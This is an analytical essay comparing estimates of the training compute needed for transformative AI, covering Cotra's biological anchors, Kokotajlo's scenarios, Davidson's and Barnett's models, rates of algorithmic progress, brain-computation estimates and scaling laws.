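Anyone more confident than Cotra that 10^35 FLOP is enough has to move probability from above that point to below it. The simplest way is to rescale her distribution on each side while keeping its shape. Raising the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough from 50% to 80% multiplies every probability below that point by 1.6 and every probability above it by 0.4. The new median is the amount of compute at which her original cumulative probability was 50% / 1.6, or about 31%.

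To see how far this moves the median, suppose that Cotra's distribution is a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on 10^35 with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. That is a good match for the lower half of her mixture if each anchor has a spread of three or four. The 31% point is then about 2.4 orders of magnitude below the old median, at 4 × 10^32 FLOP. Other answers give these results:

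| Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability that 3 × 10^29 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Cotra) | 10^35 | 14% |
| 65% (Carlsmith) | 3 × 10^33 | 18% |
| 80% | 4 × 10^32 | 22% |
| 90% (Kokotajlo) | 10^32 | 24% |
| 99% | 5 × 10^31 | 27% |

Kokotajlo does a similar calculation with dates and finds that going from 50% to 80% moves Cotra's median year from about 2050 to about 2040. As the table shows, even complete certainty that 10^35 FLOP is enough would only lower the median to Cotra's old 25% point, about 4 × 10^31 FLOP.

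### Where the probability goes

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret question this step in their *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). Shimi gives the analogy that learning that a trillion dollars would be enough to make something is no reason to think a million would be. The scenarios use about 10^35 FLOP, so he would put the extra probability at that amount or just below it.

Kokotajlo answers with an analogy. Someone with no idea how much steel a local bridge will need might consider anything from 100 to a billion tons. On learning that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should rule out the largest amounts and raise the probability of all the others, including the smallest. They have no reason to concentrate the probability near 450,000 tons.

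Collman shows that when evidence rules out an outcome, scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion isn't always right. Suppose you toss two coins. You score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Then you learn that the second coin is heads, which makes a score of 3 impossible. Scaling up the other two in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the correct answer is 50% each. Learning about the second coin doesn't change the odds for the first, so the probability of scoring 1 stays at 50% and all the probability from 3 goes to 2.

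Something similar could be true of AI. If a very low requirement depends on a lucky discovery, then evidence that ordinary scaling works by 10^35 FLOP should do little to change its probability. Collman thinks the probability of low requirements should rise by somewhere between zero and the full proportional increase. Kokotajlo accepts that the proportional rule doesn't apply automatically, but points out that the case for 10^35 is almost as strong for 10^34 or 10^33, so some of the probability just below the ceiling should move to lower amounts as well.

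The disagreement matters less for the median than for the low end. In the table's 80% case, leaving the probability below 3 × 10^29 at its old 14% instead of raising it to 22% increases the median only from 4 × 10^32 to 8 × 10^32 FLOP. If all the extra probability goes between 10^33 and 10^35, which is close to Shimi's view, the median is about 5 × 10^33, still 20 times lower than Cotra's.

Kokotajlo also argues from the shape of the distribution. Suppose someone puts 80% of their probability on the 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, but only 20% on the first six of them. The upper six then hold 60%, an average of ten percentage points each, while everything beyond them shares 20%. He asks why anyone should consider 11 orders of magnitude so much more likely than 13, given how little is known. Shimi thinks such a drop can make sense because if a trillion times more compute fails, there is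 probably some fundamental obstacle that another factor of ten won't remove. This justifies a low probability just above 12 orders of magnitude. It doesn't explain why probability should be concentrated just below 12, since Kokotajlo chose that number and it doesn't reflect any fact about intelligence.

### Kokotajlo's median of 3 × 10^29

Kokotajlo suggests that someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 orders of magnitude more compute would be enough should give at least 50% to nine (3 × 10^32 FLOP) and 25% to six (3 × 10^29 FLOP). These figures are close to the proportional result in the table. His own median was much lower, at 3 × 10^29 FLOP, because he gives the first six orders of magnitude about as much probability as the next six. If all 12 together have 90%, each half has 45%, which puts the median just above 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

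The scenarios give little support for going that low. With 3 × 10^29 FLOP, OmegaStar would get less than a third of AlphaStar's practice at a single game, Crystal Nights would have to be some 300 billion times more efficient than evolution, and Neuromorph would have 30,000 simulated years instead of ten billion. Only the language model remains plausible, because Kokotajlo estimates from the trends of the time that about 10^29 FLOP would be enough to surpass people at predicting text. His median therefore depends mainly on whether a model that predicts text that well would be transformative. He says he deliberately wrote about 12 orders of magnitude rather than six, partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs that people might soon be able to build.

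After Davidson released his model, Kokotajlo suggested running it with 3 × 10^29 FLOP for full automation instead of 10^36. He also recommended reducing the effective FLOP gap from 10^4 to 10^2, so that automating 20% of tasks would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and doubling the setting for how strongly research effort improves algorithms. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway progress by mid-2028. However, Kokotajlo's 3 × 10^29 was a median for transformative AI, while Davidson's setting is for full automation, so by Davidson's tenfold conversion between the two, Kokotajlo should have entered 3 × 10^30.

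### Barnett's ceiling

Barnett reasoned similarly when he first proposed the Direct Approach. His hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP is higher than Kokotajlo's ceiling, but he can derive it from a scaling law, while Kokotajlo's depends on readers finding five imagined projects convincing.

Cutting off the bell curve used here at a ceiling of 10^40 FLOP lowers its median only from 10^35 to about 10^34. Barnett's central range, from 10^30 to 10^35, is centred on about 3 × 10^32. The rest of the difference comes from his judgement that the true requirement is well below the ceiling.

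## Converting the estimates to one baseline year

Suppose one forecaster thinks transformative AI would take 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and another thinks it would take 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The two forecasters agree if better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 4.6 every year, because three years of progress would then reduce it by a factor of about 100. If progress was slower than that, the second forecaster expects transformative AI to take less compute than the first does, and if it was faster, the reverse is true.

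The published estimates assume algorithms from different years. Cotra, Davidson and Kokotajlo use 2020, Barnett's first proposal uses 2022, and his later estimate and the Direct Approach use 2023.

### Effective compute

To compare training runs from different years, forecasters count better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a baseline year. Epoch AI defines it as the physical compute that the same performance would take if algorithms had not improved. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then t years after the baseline:

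effective compute = physical compute × g^t

requirement with newer algorithms = requirement with baseline algorithms / g^t

A forecaster can raise the compute of new training runs or lower the requirement, but doing both would count the same progress twice.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The actual compute used grew 300,000-fold, and the remaining factor of 25 is the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency.

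Researchers often report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every h years, g is 2^(1/h). A halving time of eight months makes g about 2.8, which is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, which makes g about 1.3. The evidence available to her suggested a faster decline. Hernandez and Brown had trained image classifiers from different years until they matched AlexNet, a 2012 system. The compute needed fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. That result is somewhat fragile, because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

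Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Cotra chose a slower rate partly because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress elsewhere. Barnett similarly says in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that some ways of classifying images more efficiently are no use for anything else.

A later study of image models, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), found a faster rate. Effective compute doubled about every nine months (95% interval 3.6 to 25 months), which is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI used this rate in its Direct Approach model but adjusted it for differences between image models and potentially transformative ones. The median adjustment among its staff lowers the rate by about a third, to a factor of 1.8 a year. The model also caps the total gain after 2023, at a median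 of about five orders of magnitude.

The usual figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The fit let each parameter and each training token count for more in later years. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. It therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three.

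Their calculation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so the larger ones do better only because they had more compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raises the score by 0.168. The best models' scores rose by 0.297 a year beyond what their compute could explain, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

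The 0.168 comes from only 12 Llama models, and the result differs between families. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of four a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took several scores on a benchmark index and measured how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each one fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60. The individual results range from 2 to 30,000, partly because some of the first models to reach a score used compute inefficiently. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched one score with far less compute about a week after Grok 3 first reached it, and Scher points out that algorithms did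 not improve tenfold in that week.

Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how little compute developers need to repeat what someone has already done. They can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation won't give another 10^25 FLOP model abilities that no model has yet. The first transformative model would have no stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up rate is too high for converting these estimates.

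Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a factor of about three a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the 2025 figure with older estimates and notes that it is close to the rate for training. This somewhat supports a factor of three, although a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about four from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

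*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes much less to algorithms. While compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He warns that he might give a different answer on another day.

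| Basis of the rate | Factor per year | Shift over three years (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Image models matched to AlexNet | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Image models, statistical estimate | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Price of running open models | 3 | 1.4 |
| Combined benchmarks | 6 | 2.3 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 3.0 |
| Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 3.6 to 5.3 |

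### The estimates with 2023 algorithms

The next table converts each estimate to 2023 algorithms at three rates of algorithmic progress: Cotra's, a factor of three a year and a factor of six a year. For estimates that assume 2020 algorithms, this means dividing by 2.3, 27 or 216.

| Estimate | Milestone | Kind of figure | Baseline year | Published (FLOP) | At Cotra's rate | At 3 a year | At 6 a year |
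|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, anchors combined | Transformative AI | Median | 2020 | 10^35 | 4 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Davidson | All cognitive tasks | Median | 2020 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^33 |
| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks | Best guess | 2020 | 10^32 | 4 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Kokotajlo, five projects | Transformative AI | 90% likely to be enough | 2020 | 10^35 | 4 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^32 |
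| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | Median | 2020 | 3 × 10^29 | 10^29 | 10^28 | 10^27 |
| Barnett, first proposal | Transformative AI | Upper bound | 2022 | 10^40 | 8 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^39 |
| Barnett, first proposal | Transformative AI | Middle of central range | 2022 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^32 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Direct Approach, worked case | Papers that pass as an expert's | Soft upper bound | 2023 | 10^35 | 10^35 | 10^35 | 10^35 |
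| Direct Approach, adjusted | Transformative AI | Central | 2023 | 1.5 × 10^32 | 1.5 × 10^32 | 1.5 × 10^32 | 1.5 × 10^32 |
| Barnett, later estimate | Transformative AI | Central | 2023 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |

Cotra's published median is 1,000 times Barnett's later estimate. After conversion to the same baseline year, it is still about 440 times as high at her own rate of algorithmic progress, 37 times at a factor of three a year, and 5 times at a factor of six. The two would be equal at a factor of ten. Measured in orders of magnitude, the difference in baseline year therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap at a factor of three a year, and more than three-quarters of it at a factor of six. Davidson's median for all cognitive tasks would equal Barnett's estimate only if algorithms had improved by a factor of more than 20 a year.

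Kokotajlo's median is about 300 times lower than Barnett's estimate before conversion and about 9,000 times lower after conversion at a factor of three a year. The gap between Kokotajlo and Davidson, more than six orders of magnitude, stays the same whatever the rate, because both assume 2020 algorithms. Using 2026 as the common baseline wouldn't change any of these comparisons, since it would lower every converted figure by the same additional factor.

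A factor of three a year probably suits the period from 2020 to 2023 best. Scher's data start in March 2023, so his rates mostly describe later progress. The factor of six also covers later years, when progress seems to have been faster. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models' capability scores began improving nearly twice as fast around April 2024.

The baseline years are imprecise. Epoch AI gives its requirement for 2023 algorithms, but its simulation counts algorithmic progress from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues published the scaling law it uses. It is unclear whether Davidson's 10^36 assumes 2020 or 2022 algorithms. This hardly matters at his slow rate of progress, but if algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, it changes the converted estimate by a factor of nine.

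Developers also differ in efficiency within a single year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. This is more than the 27-fold gain from three years of progress at a factor of three a year. "2023 algorithms" could therefore mean very different levels of efficiency, depending on whose algorithms the forecaster has in mind.

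### Gains that grow with scale

The conversion rule assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

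They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The change to transformers contributes a factor of 352 to this gain.

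This affects the conversion because GPT-3 already used the transformer, which dates from 2017, so the 2020 baseline includes the largest single gain in the historical record. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a gain of about 9.5, some of which also came before 2020. Gundlach and colleagues leave out better training data, which they think could be worth up to another factor of three. Including it could raise the gain to about 29, close to the 27 in the table's middle column. The middle column is therefore plausible mainly if better data contributed a lot.

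They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used for comparison. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. These models become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no yearly progress. In the later paper *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency at fixed data and model size improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or only fourfold over three years.

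If gains depend on scale, the multiplier must be a function of compute. Gundlach and colleagues write it as f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one using C. A requirement R then becomes R/f(R). Even a slight dependence on scale matters over many orders of magnitude. Suppose the gain from 2020 to 2023 is 27-fold at 10^24 FLOP and grows as the 0.05 power of compute. At 10^35 FLOP it would be about 96-fold, and Cotra's median would fall to 10^33 FLOP, instead of the 4 × 10^33 FLOP implied by a constant 27-fold gain.

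Nobody has measured f anywhere near 10^35 FLOP. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and he thinks extrapolating them even to 10^23 is heroic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the evidence as conclusive against a single multiplier. As an extreme alternative, it describes a model in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that model, improvements that do nothing for a small run could still reduce a requirement of 10^35 FLOP.

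Ho suspects better data explains much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. He doubts their designs differ enough to explain this, but developers have also moved from raw web text to carefully processed and artificial data aimed at the tasks they care about. If better data is the main source of progress, the compute requirement may fall more slowly for tasks such as original science, for which good training data is harder to make.

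### Improvements after pre-training

Developers usually pre-train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or reason at length. The factor of three a year from Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, and later improvements can be large. Ho and colleagues list an estimate by Davidson and others that an individual technique usually helps as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Another estimate puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold on science and mathematics tests.

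Little is public about how much compute developers spend on this later training, so there is no reliable yearly rate. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of a factor of three a year, without explaining it. Multiplying that by the factor of three for pre-training would give a factor of nine a year, close to Ho's guess of ten.

Comparing Cotra's median with the Direct Approach requires the pre-training rate, because the Direct Approach extrapolates a scaling law for pre-training. Counting later improvements for Cotra but not for the Direct Approach would make the two estimates seem closer than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, and Davidson already estimates separately how much extra running time could reduce the training requirement. Reducing his 10^36 by the full gain from reasoning would therefore count part of that benefit twice.

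### Can old algorithms reach new abilities?

Efficiency gains are easiest to measure on tasks that older algorithms could already do. Hernandez and Brown could measure the progress since AlexNet, but they could not observe how much compute the algorithms of 2012 would have needed to match the best systems of 2019. They thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that better algorithms can both save compute and make qualitatively new capabilities possible.

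An older type of model may have a permanent weakness, like the one that could make the Direct Approach fail, that keeps it from reaching the target with any amount of compute. The compute requirement with the old algorithm is then infinite, so dividing it by the yearly gain doesn't give the requirement with the new one.

Cotra and Davidson partly avoid this problem because they don't assume researchers must use the exact methods of 2020. Davidson allows researchers years of experiments, during which they might well discover techniques that help only at large scale. Ho gives training on human feedback and training to reason as likely examples, since both would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

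An estimate "with 2020 algorithms" may already include some of the improvements that developers made between 2020 and 2023. Dividing it by the full gain over those years would then count those improvements twice. The converted figures for Cotra and Davidson may therefore be too low, even if the yearly rate is right.

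## How large a model each method assumes

Forecasters who assume the same algorithms can still disagree about how large the model has to be. Cotra starts with a model size of 3 × 10^14 parameters, which she bases on the brain's processing power. Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach starts with a target loss and calculates the model size that reaches it with the least compute, which is about 4 × 10^15 parameters in the worked case.

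| Estimate | Where the size comes from | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Network anchors | The brain's processing power | 3 × 10^14 |
| Genome anchor | Bytes in the human genome | 7.5 × 10^8 |
| Direct Approach, ceiling | Cheapest way to reach the target loss | 4 × 10^15 |
| Direct Approach, central estimate | Cheapest use of the reduced compute | 2 × 10^14 |
| OmegaStar | AlphaStar enlarged ten million times | 10^15 |
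| GPT-7 | Chosen for the thought experiment | 10^17 |

### How much computation a brain performs

Cotra's figure for the brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

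Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates how much compute would be enough, which may be more than is necessary. He compares the project to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

He gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals between nerve cells:

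1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. One FLOP is enough to add a signal's strength to the receiving neuron's total. Allowing up to 100 FLOP for more complicated effects gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

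Computing whether a neuron fires takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s, depending on the model, or about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within that range too. He expects other processes, such as the spread of chemicals between cells, to add little, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signals.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith rejects this rate because it would take too much energy. By one calculation he cites, even an average of 1.8 times a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

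His other methods start from different evidence:

| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, visual cortex | Scale up a network that classifies images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Scale up models of what the retina does | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the minimum energy for erasing a bit | At most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Scale up from the brain's signals, using the ratio in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

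The lowest estimate based on the visual cortex shows how rough these estimates are. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so recognising images at that rate would take about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that matching human vision would take ten times as much compute, and that recognising images is a tenth of what the visual cortex does, which puts the visual cortex at 10^12 FLOP/s. It has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. More cautious guesses about the same quantities raise the result more than a thousandfold.

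Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. The higher estimates come mostly from assuming that small details matter. In one study, researchers needed a large artificial network to predict the behaviour of a single neuron in detail. Running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives, would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

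Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more convincing, and one of his examples supports him well. Suppose someone who didn't understand computer chips applied the mechanistic method to the V100, a processor for AI work. It has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14. The estimate is 200,000 times too high, although every count in it is correct, because it describes the chip at the wrong level of detail. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute for the same reason. But Carlsmith warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers, and he isn't a neuroscientist.

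### From FLOP/s to parameters

Cotra raises her estimate from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per subjective second to allow for the inferior designs of 2020. To convert this into a number of parameters, she estimates how many FLOP per second the model performs for each parameter. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expects a model working at human speed to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. For comparison, a synapse carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, and human reaction times correspond to 4 to 10 actions a second.

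Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra thinks the ratio is more likely to be high than low, because researchers would try to use fewer parameters to reduce the amount of data needed. She settles on about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.

Cotra notes that 3 × 10^14 parameters is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. As support for her estimate, this is close to circular, because Carlsmith's main method starts from the number of synapses. In the middle of his ranges, 3 × 10^14 synapses each carry about 0.3 signals a second at 10 FLOP per signal, which is about 3 FLOP per synapse per second and 10^15 FLOP per second in total. Cotra multiplies this total by 10 and divides by 30, which returns the number of synapses. Without the tenfold allowance, she would have got 3 × 10^13 parameters. The match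 shows that her assumptions are consistent with treating a parameter as a synapse, but not that a parameter can do as much as a synapse.

### Why size counts twice

A larger model takes more compute to run and needs more training data. In Cotra's formula, ten times the parameters therefore requires about 63 times the training compute, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. The factor is larger under other assumptions about data. It is 100 if the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and about 160 under the scaling law behind the Direct Approach.

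An error in the estimate of the brain therefore almost doubles, in orders of magnitude, by the time it reaches the training requirement. The table starts from Cotra's medians for the short and medium horizons and changes only the brain's FLOP/s:

| Brain (FLOP/s) | Parameters | Short horizon (FLOP) | Medium horizon (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^30 |
| 10^14 | 3 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
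| 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^31 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 10^16 | 3 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^36 |
| 10^17 | 3 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^34 | 10^38 |
| 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^45 |

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, but the resulting training requirement spans more than seven. Only the horizon, with a range of nine orders of magnitude, affects Cotra's network anchors more. If a brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, training a model to match it would take more compute than her estimate for all of evolution, even with a short horizon.

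### Size as a result

The Direct Approach derives model size from a loss, so the size is only as certain as that loss. If the slowdown factor is 290, near the top of Epoch AI's range, the model that takes the least compute to train has about 3 × 10^13 parameters. If the factor is 10, it has about 6 × 10^17. Cotra's 3 × 10^14 falls between these sizes, but so does almost every other size that anyone has proposed.

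A developer can also reach the same loss with a model smaller than the size that minimizes training compute, by training it on more text. According to the scaling law, a model half that size needs 2.4 times as much text and 21% more compute. A model a third that size needs 5.3 times as much text and 76% more compute. Below about a tenth of that size, no amount of text is enough, because the loss due to the model's limited size is above the target on its own.

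For the worked case, this sets a minimum of about 4 × 10^14 parameters, just above Cotra's figure. A model with Cotra's number of parameters, trained on unlimited text, would pass as an expert for about 19,000 tokens, slightly less than the 21,000 required. If it were trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of compute, it would pass for about 8,700 tokens, or one and a half papers, and training would take about 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP.

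### The cost of a brain-sized language model

A common rule of thumb for training language models, 20 tokens of text per parameter, provides a simple check on Cotra's requirement. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, and training it would take 6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15), or about 10^31 FLOP. This matches Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor, which she published two years before the research behind the rule.

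The agreement is limited evidence because the two calculations share assumptions. Both start from 3 × 10^14 parameters, so their agreement can't show that this is the right size. They also assume almost the same training compute per second. At human reading speed, a language model processes about 4.7 tokens a second, and training on those tokens takes about 28 FLOP per parameter, close to the 30 that Cotra assumes.

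The remaining factor is the amount of experience. A person would need about 1.3 × 10^15 seconds to read 6 × 10^15 tokens. Cotra's formula gives a model of this size 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two seconds of reading per data point, whereas her median for the short horizon is 32 seconds. The totals match only because her published median is about 20 times lower than the product of her central values.

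The check shows that the short-horizon anchor is roughly the compute needed to train a brain-sized language model in the ordinary way, but not that such a model would be transformative. By the Direct Approach's formula, it would pass as an expert for only about 4,500 tokens, less than the length of an average paper. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also comes from much smaller models. For a model this large, the optimum under the scaling law is about 660 tokens per parameter, which raises the training compute from 10^31 to 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP.

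### The models that developers build

The language models people use are much smaller than a brain by this measure. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 300 times fewer than Cotra's model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are divided into blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. As a result, the model uses only about 32 billion parameters, or 3%, for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

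This design weakens the link between a model's computation and its parameter count. At human reading speed, Kimi K2 performs about 0.3 FLOP per parameter per second, which is within Cotra's range but about a hundredth of the ratio she chose. With Kimi K2's ratio, a model that performed 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10^16 parameters. Alternatively, a developer could keep 3 × 10^14 parameters and make only 3% of them active. Training that model on 20 tokens for every parameter, active or not, would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, compared with 10^31 if all the parameters were active. The synapse analogy doesn't determine which of these models should be compared to a brain.

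Developers also keep models small to reduce the compute needed to run them. They train a model once, but running it takes about two FLOP per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. By the scaling law, the half-sized model that takes 21% more compute to train uses less compute in total once it has processed about 1.25 times as many tokens for users as the larger model had in training. A popular model can process many times that number.

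These costs would matter more for a transformative model, which has to be cheap enough to use throughout the economy. At the 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, running Cotra's model at human speed would cost about $90 an hour. The largest Direct Approach model in the first table would cost about $340 an hour, and Kimi K2 about a quarter of a cent.

The abilities of these small models are the best evidence against the synapse analogy. Cotra estimates that a mouse has about 10^12 synapses and a brain that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s. Kimi K2 has about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses and uses less computation per second, yet it can write working software and answer graduate-level science questions. It is also far more capable than GPT-3, while using less than a fifth as many parameters per token. One of the "intuitively compelling guesses" in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With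 Bio Anchors?* is that human-level AI needs about as much computing capacity as a brain, which seems much too high for work with text.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that no such system is transformative yet. Cotra never claimed that useful work takes a brain-sized model. In 2020 she expected networks with short horizons to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human labour, including customer service and routine programming. She thought a transformative model would also have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and a model can write good software without that ability. She also expected a mouse-sized network trained specifically to learn new tasks to be much better at learning them than a mouse, because mice evolved to survive.

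The reply protects her estimate from refutation, but it also means the analogy predicts little about any system less capable than a transformative one. The evidence so far is hard to reconcile with her assumption that artificial networks need ten times as much computation as a brain for the same work. Dropping that assumption would lower the medium-horizon median from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. But her assumption is about the designs of 2020, while Kimi K2 uses the algorithms and data of 2025. Anyone who drops the assumption because of newer models and also divides the requirement by the full gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 would count some of that gain twice.

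## What the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's scaling law did

Cotra's network anchors require a rule for how much data a brain-sized model needs, and the Direct Approach requires a formula for how loss falls with compute. Researchers get both by studying smaller models. Kaplan's scaling law, the leading one in 2020, implied that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. Chinchilla's law, which replaced it in 2022, implied that they should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. This change raises some estimates of required compute and lowers others.

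### Large models and little text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power of model size, text or compute, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. If developers divide their compute in the best way, the loss is:

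L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.05

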